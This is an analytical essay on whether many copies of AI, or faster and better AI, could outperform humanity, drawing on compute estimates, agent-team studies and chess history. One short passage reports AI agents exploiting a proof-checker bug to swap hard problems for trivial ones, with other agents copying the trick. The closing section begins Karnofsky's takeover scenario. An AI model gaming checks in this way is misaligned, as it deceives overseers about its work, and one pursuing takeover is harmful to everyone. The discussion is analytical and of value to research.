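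Systems from the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI also produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time a computer needs to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. If any of the refutations is correct, AI will have overturned an assumption that many other results depend on.

AI exceeded the individual standard with the two proofs, which no individual had found. The proofs are also good evidence that AI can exceed the collective standard on single tasks, because communities of researchers had not found them either. The evidence is not conclusive, because no field has ever organised itself in the way that Genewein and colleagues imagine. Mathematicians mostly work alone or in small teams, and few spend years on a conjecture that may ruin their careers. Tens of thousands of them working together for ten years might have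 succeeded. However, a proof often depends on the best member of a group, and the ability of the best member rises only slowly as the group grows.

Genewein and colleagues also mention faster methods that AI found for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI produced in a single batch. AI's strength in mathematics is evidently broad. But a list of successes does not show how often AI fails, and an ASI would have to excel in many other fields too.

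Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a program can check a proof, and an AI can make many attempts without waiting for an experiment. In most other work, it is harder to know whether an answer is good. Even automatic checking can go wrong. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick, although some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers.

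A single AI system's abilities can be very uneven. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) tested AI on a range of mental abilities drawn from research on human intelligence. Systems at the time could do only about half of the tests, many of which people find simple, but they were far better than people at some tasks. AI has improved a lot since then, but the study shows that success at very hard tasks does not guarantee success at easier ones.

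Genewein and colleagues argue that AI has so far mostly explored ideas that people had already developed, and that an ASI might also have to create entirely new ways of thinking. One of their examples is a 2016 move by AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised expert commentators and proved highly effective, but it was still part of a game that people had invented. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder test, which is whether an AI that knew only what Einstein knew in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. Proving a conjecture that people have already stated does not test this ability. Nobody yet has a practical test of whether an AI is superhuman in general.

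## Whether many copies of a human-level AI would outperform humanity

An AI system might exceed humanity even if none of its copies were cleverer than a person. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Developers can copy any AI they build, including one that matches a capable person.
2. Training an AI takes so much computing power that the same hardware can afterwards run a great many copies.
3. Copies can coordinate better than people do.
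4. Together, the copies could therefore do more than all of humanity.

"Human-level" here means able to do anything a person could do remotely from a computer. Copying such an AI would not add capacity for manual work, so the argument covers jobs such as accountancy but not bricklaying.

Operators can easily copy an AI, since they can duplicate its memory along with its program. It is less certain that a human-level AI exists yet. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the group's standard for an employee. If every copy fails at a task, running more copies won't help unless they can split the task into parts they can do.

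### How many copies could run

Training a model takes much more computing power than running a single copy, because the model works through far more text and practice problems during training than one copy handles in a working day. In the 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky used this difference to estimate how many copies could run. Karnofsky asked whether the copies could overpower people, but his estimate also bears on whether they could outperform people.

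The inputs came from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need. Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds of work. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the computing power that trained the AI could run about 300 million copies for a year.

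How many copies could run at once depends on how long training took. Hardware that finished training in a year could run about 300 million copies. Hardware that finished in three months must be four times as powerful, so it could run about 1.3 billion.

Karnofsky noted that several hundred million copies would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, but only 5–10% of the world's working-age population. To reach billions, the copies would have to earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

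This estimate is now mainly of historical interest. It described an AI that might arrive around 2036, and both inputs were very uncertain. Recent models also often reason at length before they answer, which takes more computing power. If the first human-level AI needed 1,000 times as much computing power per copy as Karnofsky assumed, there would be 300,000 copies instead of 300 million.

Later estimates start from actual hardware. For Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025), researchers used OpenAI's chips and ChatGPT's traffic to estimate that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. They converted tokens into workers in two ways:

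- A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens equal the daily thinking of about 80 million people.
- GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, it did the work of between 2.4 million and 24 million people.

Combining the two gave a middle estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain gives only about 100,000 workers. These workers could only do the tasks that GPT-5 could do.

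A report from October 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, estimates that the AI chips shipped worldwide through 2027 will have enough memory to run 33 million to 171 million agents at once if they use the best models, or billions if they use efficient open ones. Agents can work 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour week. If each did as much per hour as a person, the agents using the best models would match about 140 million to 720 million full-time workers.

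Forecasts for future systems fall in a similar range. *Counting AGIs*, a review of such estimates, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner as expecting perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. That equals 50 million copies at human speed, although the copies in this forecast are superintelligent.

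The middle estimates are all well below eight billion copies, but humanity never puts eight billion people on one task. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies together employ about 10,000 people, so even a million human-level copies would outnumber them by about 100 to 1. On most single tasks, the number of copies would matter less than how well they worked together.

### How fast the number could grow

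The number of copies that can run grows with effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3, rounded down), which would multiply the number of copies by 10 billion in a decade. If spending on hardware stopped growing, the factor of 2.5 would drop out, leaving 4.5, which they round down to fourfold. That would still multiply the number of copies by about a million in a decade. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing power today would cost about $15,000 in eight years and just under $1,000 in ten.

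*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a higher estimate of 25-fold growth a year, from 2.5 times as much hardware for running models and a tenfold gain in efficiency. The efficiency figure is based partly on prices. Processing a million tokens with GPT-3.5 cost $20 in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance has fallen even faster, by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. However, Genewein and colleagues warn that competition between companies also lowers prices, so prices can fall faster than the computation a task needs.

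Small differences in the growth rate change the timing by years. An AI population would have to multiply by 8,000 to grow from 1 million human-equivalent workers to 8 billion. At tenfold growth per year, that would take about 3.9 years, since 10^3.9 is about 8,000.

| Growth per year | From 1 million to 8 billion | From 300 million to 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold (Genewein and colleagues, constant spending) | 6.5 years | 2.4 years |
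| Tenfold (Genewein and colleagues, rising spending) | 3.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 25-fold (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*) | 2.8 years | 1.0 years |

Recent data support the hardware part of these projections. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Epoch AI also found that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips is growing 4.1-fold a year. Bandwidth is the speed at which chips can read their memory, and it often limits how many copies can run. Genewein and colleagues' two hardware factors multiply to 3.75, close to both figures.

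These rates may not last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* projects that the largest training runs will grow another 10,000-fold before they meet limits such as electricity supply. It projects that effective training compute will grow by an average of only about fivefold a year over the next decade. If the number of copies grew at that rate, going from 1 million to 8 billion would take 5.6 years.

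Companies use only part of their hardware to run models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 44% of its computing power this way in 2025, and the rest for training and experiments. Even the hardware that runs models could run fewer copies of a smarter model instead of more copies of a human-level one.

### When copies make the same mistakes

A billion copies of one model have all had the same training, unlike eight billion people, who have had different parents, teachers and jobs. If one copy gets a tax rule wrong, the others probably do too, and asking them all will not reveal the mistake.

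The effect is easiest to calculate when a group averages its guesses. Let ρ be the correlation between any two copies' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The average of n copies' guesses is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent guesses:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. If ρ is 0.1, ten copies count as about five independent guessers, 100 copies count as nine, and a billion copies count as ten.

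Suppose each copy's guess of a pumpkin's weight is typically off by about 10 kg. If the correlation between the copies' errors (ρ) is 0.1, the average of a billion copies' guesses would typically be off by 10/√10, or about 3.2 kg. The average guess of 100 equally inaccurate people with independent errors would typically be off by only about 1 kg.

The value of 0.1 is only an illustration. People's errors are correlated too, because many people have read the same textbooks and believe the same myths. If the correlation among people were 0.05, all of humanity would count as only 20 independent guessers. Averaging helps copies less than it helps people only if the copies' errors are more alike, which seems likely when they all come from the same model.

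Shared weaknesses also limit what copies can gain from repeated attempts. Suppose an AI has no chance of solving 30% of a set of problems, and a 10% chance per attempt on each of the others. A hundred copies would solve nearly all of the others, or about 70% of the total, but even a billion copies would solve none of the remaining 30%.

Developers could make the copies less alike by training them differently. Suppose they trained ten models separately, each with a correlation of 0.1 among its own copies. If errors were unrelated between models, a large population drawn from all ten would be equivalent to 100 independent guessers instead of ten. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

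Copies could also specialise. Genewein and colleagues imagine developers training one copy as a specialist and running as many copies of it as they need. But they describe specialisation in today's AI groups as often superficial, because developers typically give the same general model different instructions. The gains often come from working in parallel instead. An AI that knew both law and chemistry would also have less reason to specialise than a person does. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group of near-identical copies can gain from teamwork.

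Correlated errors matter least when work can be split into independent tasks. A million copies can translate a million letters in the time one copy takes to translate one, though they may all mistranslate the same idiom. If human-level copies outnumbered the world's translators, they could produce more translations than all of those translators combined.

Research is harder to divide among many workers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares it with the production of goods. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output, but if two research teams do the same work, the second result is mostly worthless because everybody can already use the first. Millions of AI researchers would speed up science only to the extent that they could find different work to do and combine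 their results.

### Whether copies coordinate better than people

People lose much of their time to meetings, misunderstandings and rivalry. Genewein and colleagues expect AI copies to lose less, because they can exchange information much faster than people can talk and may all have the same goal. When one copy learns something, it can pass on the experience itself, or even the resulting changes to its model, instead of explaining it. An AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee, so a company might need fewer layers of managers.

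Communicating takes effort even when it is fast. If each of a million copies wrote a 500-token report every day and read everyone else's, each would read about 500 million tokens a day. That is roughly 2,000 times the 240,000 tokens that Epoch AI counts as a person's daily thinking. AI models read much faster than they write, but a million copies would probably still need managers or some way to ignore most of the messages.

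In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo argues that it can be useful to treat a group of AGIs working together as a single AGI. Ngo compares the group to humanity. No single person was intelligent enough to take over the world from the chimpanzees, but millions of people could because they built up knowledge over generations. Even if an AGI were trained in isolation, its developers would have strong incentives to copy it and let the copies share what they discovered.

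Ngo notes that a group can reorganise itself, for instance by changing how its members debate, which is much easier than redesigning a mind. But the parts of one mind probably work together more efficiently than the members of a group. Ngo suggests that a person with a brain twice the usual size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. If so, the computing power needed for a billion human-level copies might be better used to run fewer, more intelligent minds.

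Copies of an AI that learned to work alone might also cooperate poorly, and developers may find it hard to train them as a team. Ngo describes a problem researchers have met when rewarding a group for its joint result. An agent that starts to learn a new skill can get in the others' way, which lowers the group's reward and teaches the agent to stop trying.

Copies also might not share the same goals. Ngo expects a group whose members have different goals to be less united than a single mind. Two copies of one model may begin with the same goal, but they will work against each other, as people do, if one negotiates for a buyer and the other for a seller.

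### How teams of AI agents have performed

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI agents work together. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams of up to four. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and organised the teams in four ways:

- Independent agents worked separately, and the system simply joined their answers together.
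- Centralised agents worked under a coordinator, which divided the task and checked the results.
- Decentralised agents debated with each other until they agreed.
- Hybrid teams had a coordinator but also let agents talk to each other.

To make the comparison fair, the single agent could take about as many steps as the team combined. The results depended mainly on the type of task. The table shows each team's success rate relative to the single agent's.

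| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Common office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Running a computer by typed commands | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Teams did best at financial analysis because the agents could work on separate parts of the problem. One agent could read the news while another searched company filings and a third studied the company's operations. The coordinator then combined their findings.

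The steps in each Minecraft task had to be done in order. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the supplies, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the supplies. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the team wasted much of its limited budget on messages.

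Across all tasks and types of team, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%. Teams also used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to hurt when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. But at office work, where the single agent succeeded 63% of the time, the best teams did slightly better.

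If the rule held for stronger models, teams of copies would add little on routine tasks that one copy can do well. They might help more on problems that one copy usually fails to solve, such as famous conjectures.

The study is weaker evidence about the copy argument than its title suggests. Four agents are far fewer than a billion, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and two of the six tests used only 20 tasks for each combination of model and team. Kim and colleagues also gave teams and single agents similar budgets, so they measured whether it helps to divide a fixed amount of work among several agents. Someone running a billion copies would have far more computing power than someone running one, and could achieve more even if each copy worked less efficiently.

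Larger teams have shown diminishing returns too. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agent teams of different sizes built web applications. Token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight. In larger teams, both total and per-agent token use rose, because coordination used more tokens than the extra agents saved. This resembles Brooks's law for human programmers. However, the experiment measured efficiency, and a larger team can be less efficient and still get more done.

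AI teams have not yet shown that copies generally coordinate better than people. Teamwork improves their results most when the work divides into parts and somebody checks the results, and it can make their results much worse when each step depends on the one before. A billion human-level copies would therefore probably outperform humanity first on large amounts of work that can be split into separate tasks and checked. To outperform humanity at research, they would also need to divide problems and avoid duplicating work in ways that small AI teams have not yet demonstrated.

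### The dispute over societies of AI agents

Some researchers think that groups are the main route to more powerful AI. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that the usual picture of one enormous mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong. In their view, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand how they affected the whole economy, but the system the scribe worked in was in practice more intelligent than any scribe.

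Part of their evidence is an earlier study in which Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others found that some reasoning models simulate a debate between different points of view as they work through a problem. The models began to do this when developers rewarded them only for correct answers, and prompting them to do it more improved their accuracy. This suggests that copies of one model may approach a problem in different ways. But all the points of view in the debate come from the same training, so none can supply a fact that the training left out.

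Evans and colleagues expect hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions, to work alongside eight billion people. They think developers will have to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. A courtroom works because "judge" and "attorney" are well-defined roles that different people can fill, and groups of agents may need similar roles. If they are right, people and agents together could do far more than humanity can today, but this would not show that AI could do so without people.

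Holme, who admires Evans's work, finds the argument hollow. Holme suggests that collective stupidity may now balance collective intelligence. If so, neither people nor groups of agents may get much further than the knowledge that past generations produced and developers feed into AI. Holme also distrusts promises of imminent breakthroughs from people with a stake in them. The essay's three authors all belong to a research team at Google.

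Holme offers no measurements to support the idea of a balance and admits that nobody knows which account is right. AI also proved long-standing conjectures in 2026, which is evidence against the idea that neither people nor AI can get much further, at least in mathematics. Holme more usefully suggests that we stop arguing from analogies with human society, since AI systems may come to work in ways that have little to do with it. Scribes, courtrooms and the history of human committees cannot show how a million copies of one model would behave. Researchers could learn more by running much larger groups of agents on research problems and measuring how many new results each additional copy contributes.

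## Whether faster or better thinking can make up for smaller numbers

An AI might surpass large groups of people without running many copies, by thinking faster or by thinking better. Bostrom called these speed and quality superintelligence. They need separate arguments because speeding up a mind lets it reach the same ideas sooner, whereas improving its thinking may lead it to ideas it would never have reached.

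### Faster thinking and more workers

Suppose 300 people want to know who committed the murder in a 300-page detective novel. If each reads one page, they finish in two minutes, but nobody has followed the plot, and they will need a long meeting to work out who the murderer is. One person who reads 300 times faster can read the whole book in the same two minutes and know the answer.

Extra people help little with work like this, because each step depends on the one before. A fast worker can also do work that divides into parts, by doing the parts one after another. Someone who worked 100 times faster than normal could therefore replace 100 equally skilled colleagues at most desk jobs, but the reverse is not always true.

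To match humanity's total desk work through speed alone, one mind of ordinary ability would have to think billions of times faster than a person. An AI is more likely to match humanity through speed on long chains of reasoning, where most people would be waiting for others to finish earlier steps.

Computer hardware could allow an AI to think much faster than people do. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky notes that a neuron needs at least a thousandth of a second to recover after it fires, while a processor performs billions of operations per second. This comparison exaggerates how much faster an AI would think, because a single thought may require a huge number of operations.

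*Superintelligence FAQ* imagines an AI as able as Einstein and supposes that he made one revolutionary breakthrough every five years. If the AI thought 200 times faster than he did, it would make one about every nine days. But this assumes that Einstein needed only time to think. Astronomers had to wait for a total eclipse to test his prediction that the Sun bends starlight, and faster thinking would not have shortened that wait.

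### How waiting limits speed

Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, with 80 spent thinking and 20 spent waiting for physical experiments. If the researchers think 100 times faster, the thinking takes 0.8 weeks, but the experiments still take 20. The project now takes 20.8 weeks, so it is only about 4.8 times faster. Even if thinking took no time, the project would take 20 weeks, so faster thinking alone can't make it more than five times faster.

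This is an example of Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who made the point about computer programs in 1967. If w is the share of time that goes on waiting and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes, the whole project speeds up by this factor:

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Upper limit |
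|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50.3 times | 100 times |

Large groups of people also have to wait, and they usually have to do some of the thinking in order. Suppose the researchers could divide 40 of the 80 weeks of thinking among any number of colleagues but had to do the other 40 in sequence. Even with eight billion colleagues, the project would take at least 60 weeks (40 of thinking and 20 of waiting). One researcher who thought 100 times faster would finish in 20.8 weeks.

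Speed therefore helps most in work where thinking takes up most of the time. A mathematician who can check a proof with a computer program hardly has to wait at all, and much programming, translation and legal research also involves little waiting. By contrast, a drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however fast its designers think. Research on AI falls in between because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, even purely digital researchers must run experiments and wait for the results.

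Waiting for people also limits how much faster thinking helps. If an AI drafts a contract in a second and the other side's lawyers take a week to reply, a faster AI will not get the contract signed noticeably sooner.

Projects can spend less time waiting for experiments, however. Researchers can run several experiments at once or replace some with simulations, although Genewein and colleagues note that nobody can simulate organisms or economies precisely enough to replace every experiment. An AI that thought better as well as faster might also choose its experiments better and need fewer of them. If it cut the waiting in the 100-week project from 20 weeks to 10 and thought 100 times faster, the project would be about 9.3 times faster, which no increase in thinking speed alone could achieve.

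### Problems that need a better mind

Yudkowsky expects better ways of thinking to matter more than speed. He points out that humans did not come to dominate the planet by evolving the fastest neurons, and he doubts that people who only thought faster would count as superintelligences.

*Superintelligence FAQ* illustrates the difference with animals. Tigers may be somewhat bigger and stronger than lions, but enough lions could probably overpower them. Humans have a different kind of advantage over lions, which cannot respond to human plans or even understand them. The claim about quality is that a better mind can similarly solve some problems that no number of weaker minds could.

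The formula that Lorge and Solomon applied to group puzzles shows when adding people helps. If each person has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a million people will solve it. If each person's chance is one in a trillion, eight billion people have only a 0.8% chance. If each person's chance is zero, a crowd can solve the problem only if different members can solve different parts of it.

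A typical chess position allows about 30 moves, so a team that checks every possibility needs about 30 times as many people to look one move further ahead. If eight billion people each examined one line of play, they could look not quite seven moves ahead, counting each player's turn as one move. A player who could reliably tell which three moves in each position were worth considering could look more than 20 moves ahead with the same number of lines.

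Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that simply giving a program more computing power to search through possibilities fails on nearly all realistic problems, including chess. They attribute most breakthroughs to better ways of deciding where to search.

Weaker minds can sometimes build a tool that solves a problem they could not solve themselves. For example, the programmers who wrote the best chess engines could not have beaten them at chess. The claim that no number of weaker minds can match a better one is therefore most plausible when the weaker minds have little time or cannot tell whether a tool is working.

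### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played one game over the internet against anyone who wanted to take part. Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, counted more than 58,000 voters. Kasparov played White and moved first. He made a move every 48 hours, and his opponents, known together as the World, had about a day to vote on a reply. The World played the move with the most votes.

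Four outstanding young players, aged 14 to 19, served as coaches and independently recommended moves to the voters. Marko and Haworth (1999) estimate in *The Kasparov-World Match* that about 5,000 people typically voted, of whom 90–95% saw only the coaches' suggestions. The rest used a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became the regular analysts. Several grandmasters contributed ideas, and the team also used chess programs.

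The World surprised Kasparov on move 10 with a queen move that nobody had played in a recorded game. In Krush and Regan (1999), *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*, the 15-year-old coach Irina Krush describes finding it while studying positions on a pocket chess set. She emailed another coach about it before the vote, and two Russian grandmasters independently supported it. Kasparov called it "a great move, an important contribution to chess".

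Krush then became the team's main organiser. According to Michael Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World*, she kept a public record of possible moves and the best replies to each, so that people did not waste time on ideas others had already refuted. She collected the moves and replies from the bulletin board and from stronger players who wrote to her. From move 10 to move 50, the World played her recommendation every time.

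Kasparov could read much of the World's discussion as it planned its moves, and Nielsen reports that he made extensive use of it. He also had help from strong players and computer programs.

After four months and 62 moves, 51% of the voters chose to resign. Kasparov said he had put more energy into this game than into any other in his career.

According to Marko and Haworth, the World made its decisive mistake on move 54, when it advanced a pawn although a queen move would probably have saved the game. Krush and many of the analysts had backed the pawn move, while another coach had recommended the queen move. Better communication with the voters would therefore not have prevented the mistake, although a better way to choose between experts might have. On move 58, an email problem delayed Krush's recommendation, and the voters chose a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly, but the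 World was already in a losing position by then.

Kasparov did not fully understand the position either. He could have forced a win after the World's mistake, but it would have taken 83 moves against the best defence, and he did not find the win when he analysed the game immediately afterwards.

Nielsen thinks the game shows how much a crowd can gain from good coordination, because the World played better than any of its members could have alone. A chess player who commented on the essay replied that the crowd hardly mattered. The commenter thought Kasparov was really playing against Krush and a few grandmasters, and that the other voters either followed their advice or scattered their votes among many bad moves.

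On either reading, the game is weak evidence that one better mind can beat tens of thousands of weaker ones. Most of the tens of thousands did no analysis, and Kasparov had helpers and could read the other side's plans. The commenter also put Kasparov only 300 to 400 rating points above Krush. A player with a 350-point lead should score about 88% against the weaker player, counting a draw as half a win. That difference is large between two chess players but tiny compared with the gap between a human and a lion.

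Later games against crowds have had mixed results. In 2024 the former champion Viswanathan Anand beat a crowd of about 70,000 (Paul, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*). In 2025 the top-ranked player, Magnus Carlsen, drew with a team of more than 143,000 (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess*). The team cast 508,000 votes over 32 moves, or about 16,000 per move, so only about one member in nine voted on a typical move. On move 5, 35% of the votes went to a move that would have lost a piece for nothing, and the move the team played got only 700 more votes.

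### Chess engines against human teams

Modern chess engines give a clearer example of a large gap in quality. Carlsen's highest rating was 2,882, while the best engines are rated around 3,600 on lists that compare computers with each other. The human and computer rating scales do not match exactly, but if they did, a lead of about 700 points would mean that Carlsen at his best should score less than 2% against the engine.

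A team would do better than Carlsen alone, but it is hard to say how much better. The player who commented on Nielsen's essay guessed that three grandmasters rated about 2,500 would be favourites against Kasparov if they analysed together and made one move a day. If so, teamwork and extra time would add more than 300 points to their rating. If a team led by Carlsen gained 350 points this way, it would still be about as far behind the engine as Krush was behind Kasparov.

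A team of experts might draw some games against a chess engine, because even a perfect player cannot force a win against an opponent who makes no serious mistakes. Adding millions of weaker players would hardly help the team, since few of them would find a good move that the experts had missed. An engine therefore probably meets the collective standard at chess if the people have no computers. It is less clear how often other problems are like chess, where the rules never change and a program can play millions of practice games.

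### Whether human power comes from brains or from culture

People who expect large gains from better thinking often compare humans with other apes. Even a million times as many chimpanzees would probably not build a power station. Yudkowsky puts the human brain at about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but attributes most of the difference in ability to how the brain works. He argues that evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner if enlarging an early ancestor's brain had been enough. A modest number of changes to a brain may therefore have very large effects on ability.

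The strongest objection is that a human without other people could not build a power station either. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their power mainly to knowledge that groups accumulate over generations. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where Aboriginal people had long lived. The explorers ate a local plant called nardoo but apparently did not prepare it the way that made it safe. They had the same kind of brain as the local people but lacked their knowledge.

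The AI researcher François Chollet applied this idea to AI in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argues that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation, so a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more in the modern world than a clever person does today. If he is right, an AI could easily exceed the individual standard in raw ability and still be far below the collective standard.

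Experiments with apes give the objection some support. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged about two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on physical problems, such as keeping track of hidden objects, but much better on social ones, such as copying somebody's solution. Humans may have surpassed other apes largely because they are good at learning from each other.

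But learning from others requires a suitable brain. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn engineering, although they are surrounded by the same culture as human children. Yudkowsky treats it as an open question how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from cleverer individuals and how much from the ability to accumulate knowledge. The two are hard to separate because a cleverer individual can also learn more from others.

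### How AI inherits and shares culture

Even if Henrich and Chollet are right about people, an AI can start with human culture, because developers train it on a large part of what people have written. Today's models can take in several books in seconds, and Genewein and colleagues note that they have memorised large parts of the internet. A person may spend 20 years learning enough to contribute to one field. An AI that has learned from many fields can look for connections between them that no group of specialists has noticed.

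AI can also pass on its own discoveries quickly, because copies of the same model can directly share what they learn, for instance by averaging the changes each makes to its internal settings. Genewein and colleagues think AI culture could eventually develop much faster than human culture.

However, Genewein and colleagues caution that an AI may not learn how to make decisions by observing another agent's. For example, a copy that studies recordings of a driver can see that the car braked but may not know what the driver had noticed. They also describe Neil Lawrence's argument that people think in simple, general ideas partly because they communicate so slowly. An AI that can pass on everything in full detail may have less need to form such ideas.

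Whether an AI can add to the culture it inherits is a harder question. Genewein and colleagues describe a hypothesis by their co-author Alexander Lerchner that systems trained mainly on human ideas may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. Suppose developers trained a model on as much text as today's models learn from, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think the model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation.

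That is probably true, but no person from that time could have done it either. People needed more than two centuries of experiments and new mathematics to get from Newton to Einstein. The example shows that one mind cannot easily replace generations of research, which supports Henrich and Chollet, but it does not show that AI is worse than people at forming new ideas.

AI can go beyond human knowledge where it gets quick and reliable feedback. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and became better than any person at all three. In effect, it built up its own culture of good moves. In medicine or engineering, an AI would have to test many of its ideas on patients or machines, so its culture could grow only as fast as the tests allowed.

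### Limits on any intelligence

One limit on any AI, however fast or clever, is that some problems take an enormous amount of computation. Suppose a factory manager has to make 50 yes-or-no decisions about a schedule and knows no better method than trying every combination. There are about a quadrillion combinations (2^50), and each extra decision doubles the number. A computer a billion times faster could handle only about 30 more decisions in the same time.

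Genewein and colleagues point out that such limits often concern the worst case or the perfect answer. The factory does not need the best possible schedule, and a clever method might find a very good one in seconds. A few limits are absolute, however. For example, no program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will stop or run forever.

Other systems are hard to predict because small errors grow. If the error in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measuring today's weather 1,000 times more precisely would keep the forecast useful for only about 20 days longer. An AI could improve the forecast, but it could not remove the limit by thinking harder, because no instrument measures the whole atmosphere perfectly.

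Sometimes the necessary information does not exist. If nobody recorded a conversation 500 years ago and it left no other trace, no amount of intelligence can recover what people said. An AI may find clues that people missed, but when the evidence fits two explanations equally well, it has to collect more evidence or remain uncertain.

Physics also limits how much fast thinking can achieve. A signal takes at least 0.067 seconds to travel halfway around the Earth, which would be like an 11-minute wait for an AI that thought 10,000 times faster than a person. Very fast copies in distant data centres therefore could not work together as closely as people in the same room. Building things would still take time and energy, however good the design.

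Genewein and colleagues note that we can rarely use these general limits to work out whether a particular achievement, such as a cure for ageing, is possible. The limits also apply to people, so an AI can be more capable than humanity without being close to all-powerful. They affect the comparison mainly on tasks where people are already close to the limit. For example, neither eight billion people nor a superintelligence could predict the toss of a fair coin better than chance.

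## Whether an AI must be more capable than everyone to overpower everyone

Power here means control over resources, institutions, weapons and other people's cooperation. A brilliant engineer in a prison cell has almost no power, while a child who inherits a throne may have a great deal despite having little capability. Exceeding humanity's joint capability may therefore be neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI to overpower humanity.

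Some definitions of intelligence hide the difference between intelligence and power. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, points out that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas, Stalin was more intelligent than any physicist. A fair comparison of capability gives both sides the same starting resources, so that an army one side already commands doesn't count towards its capability.

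Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust needed to get large numbers of people to work together. For example, Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died poor, though having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and doubts that a single AI will outwit everybody. A commenter replied that AIs could also work together in large numbers, with thousands of near-identical copies pursuing shared goals in ways that people would struggle to prevent or even notice.

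### A large population of human-level AIs

In the Cold Takes post that estimated how many copies of an AI could run, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people. By "defeat" he means that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He asks readers to suppose that AIs with human-like skills in research and planning have, for whatever reason, agreed to overthrow humanity. The argument then has four steps:

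1. The first company to build such an AI runs several hundred million copies, over 100 times as many as there are people in the US armed forces and reserves.
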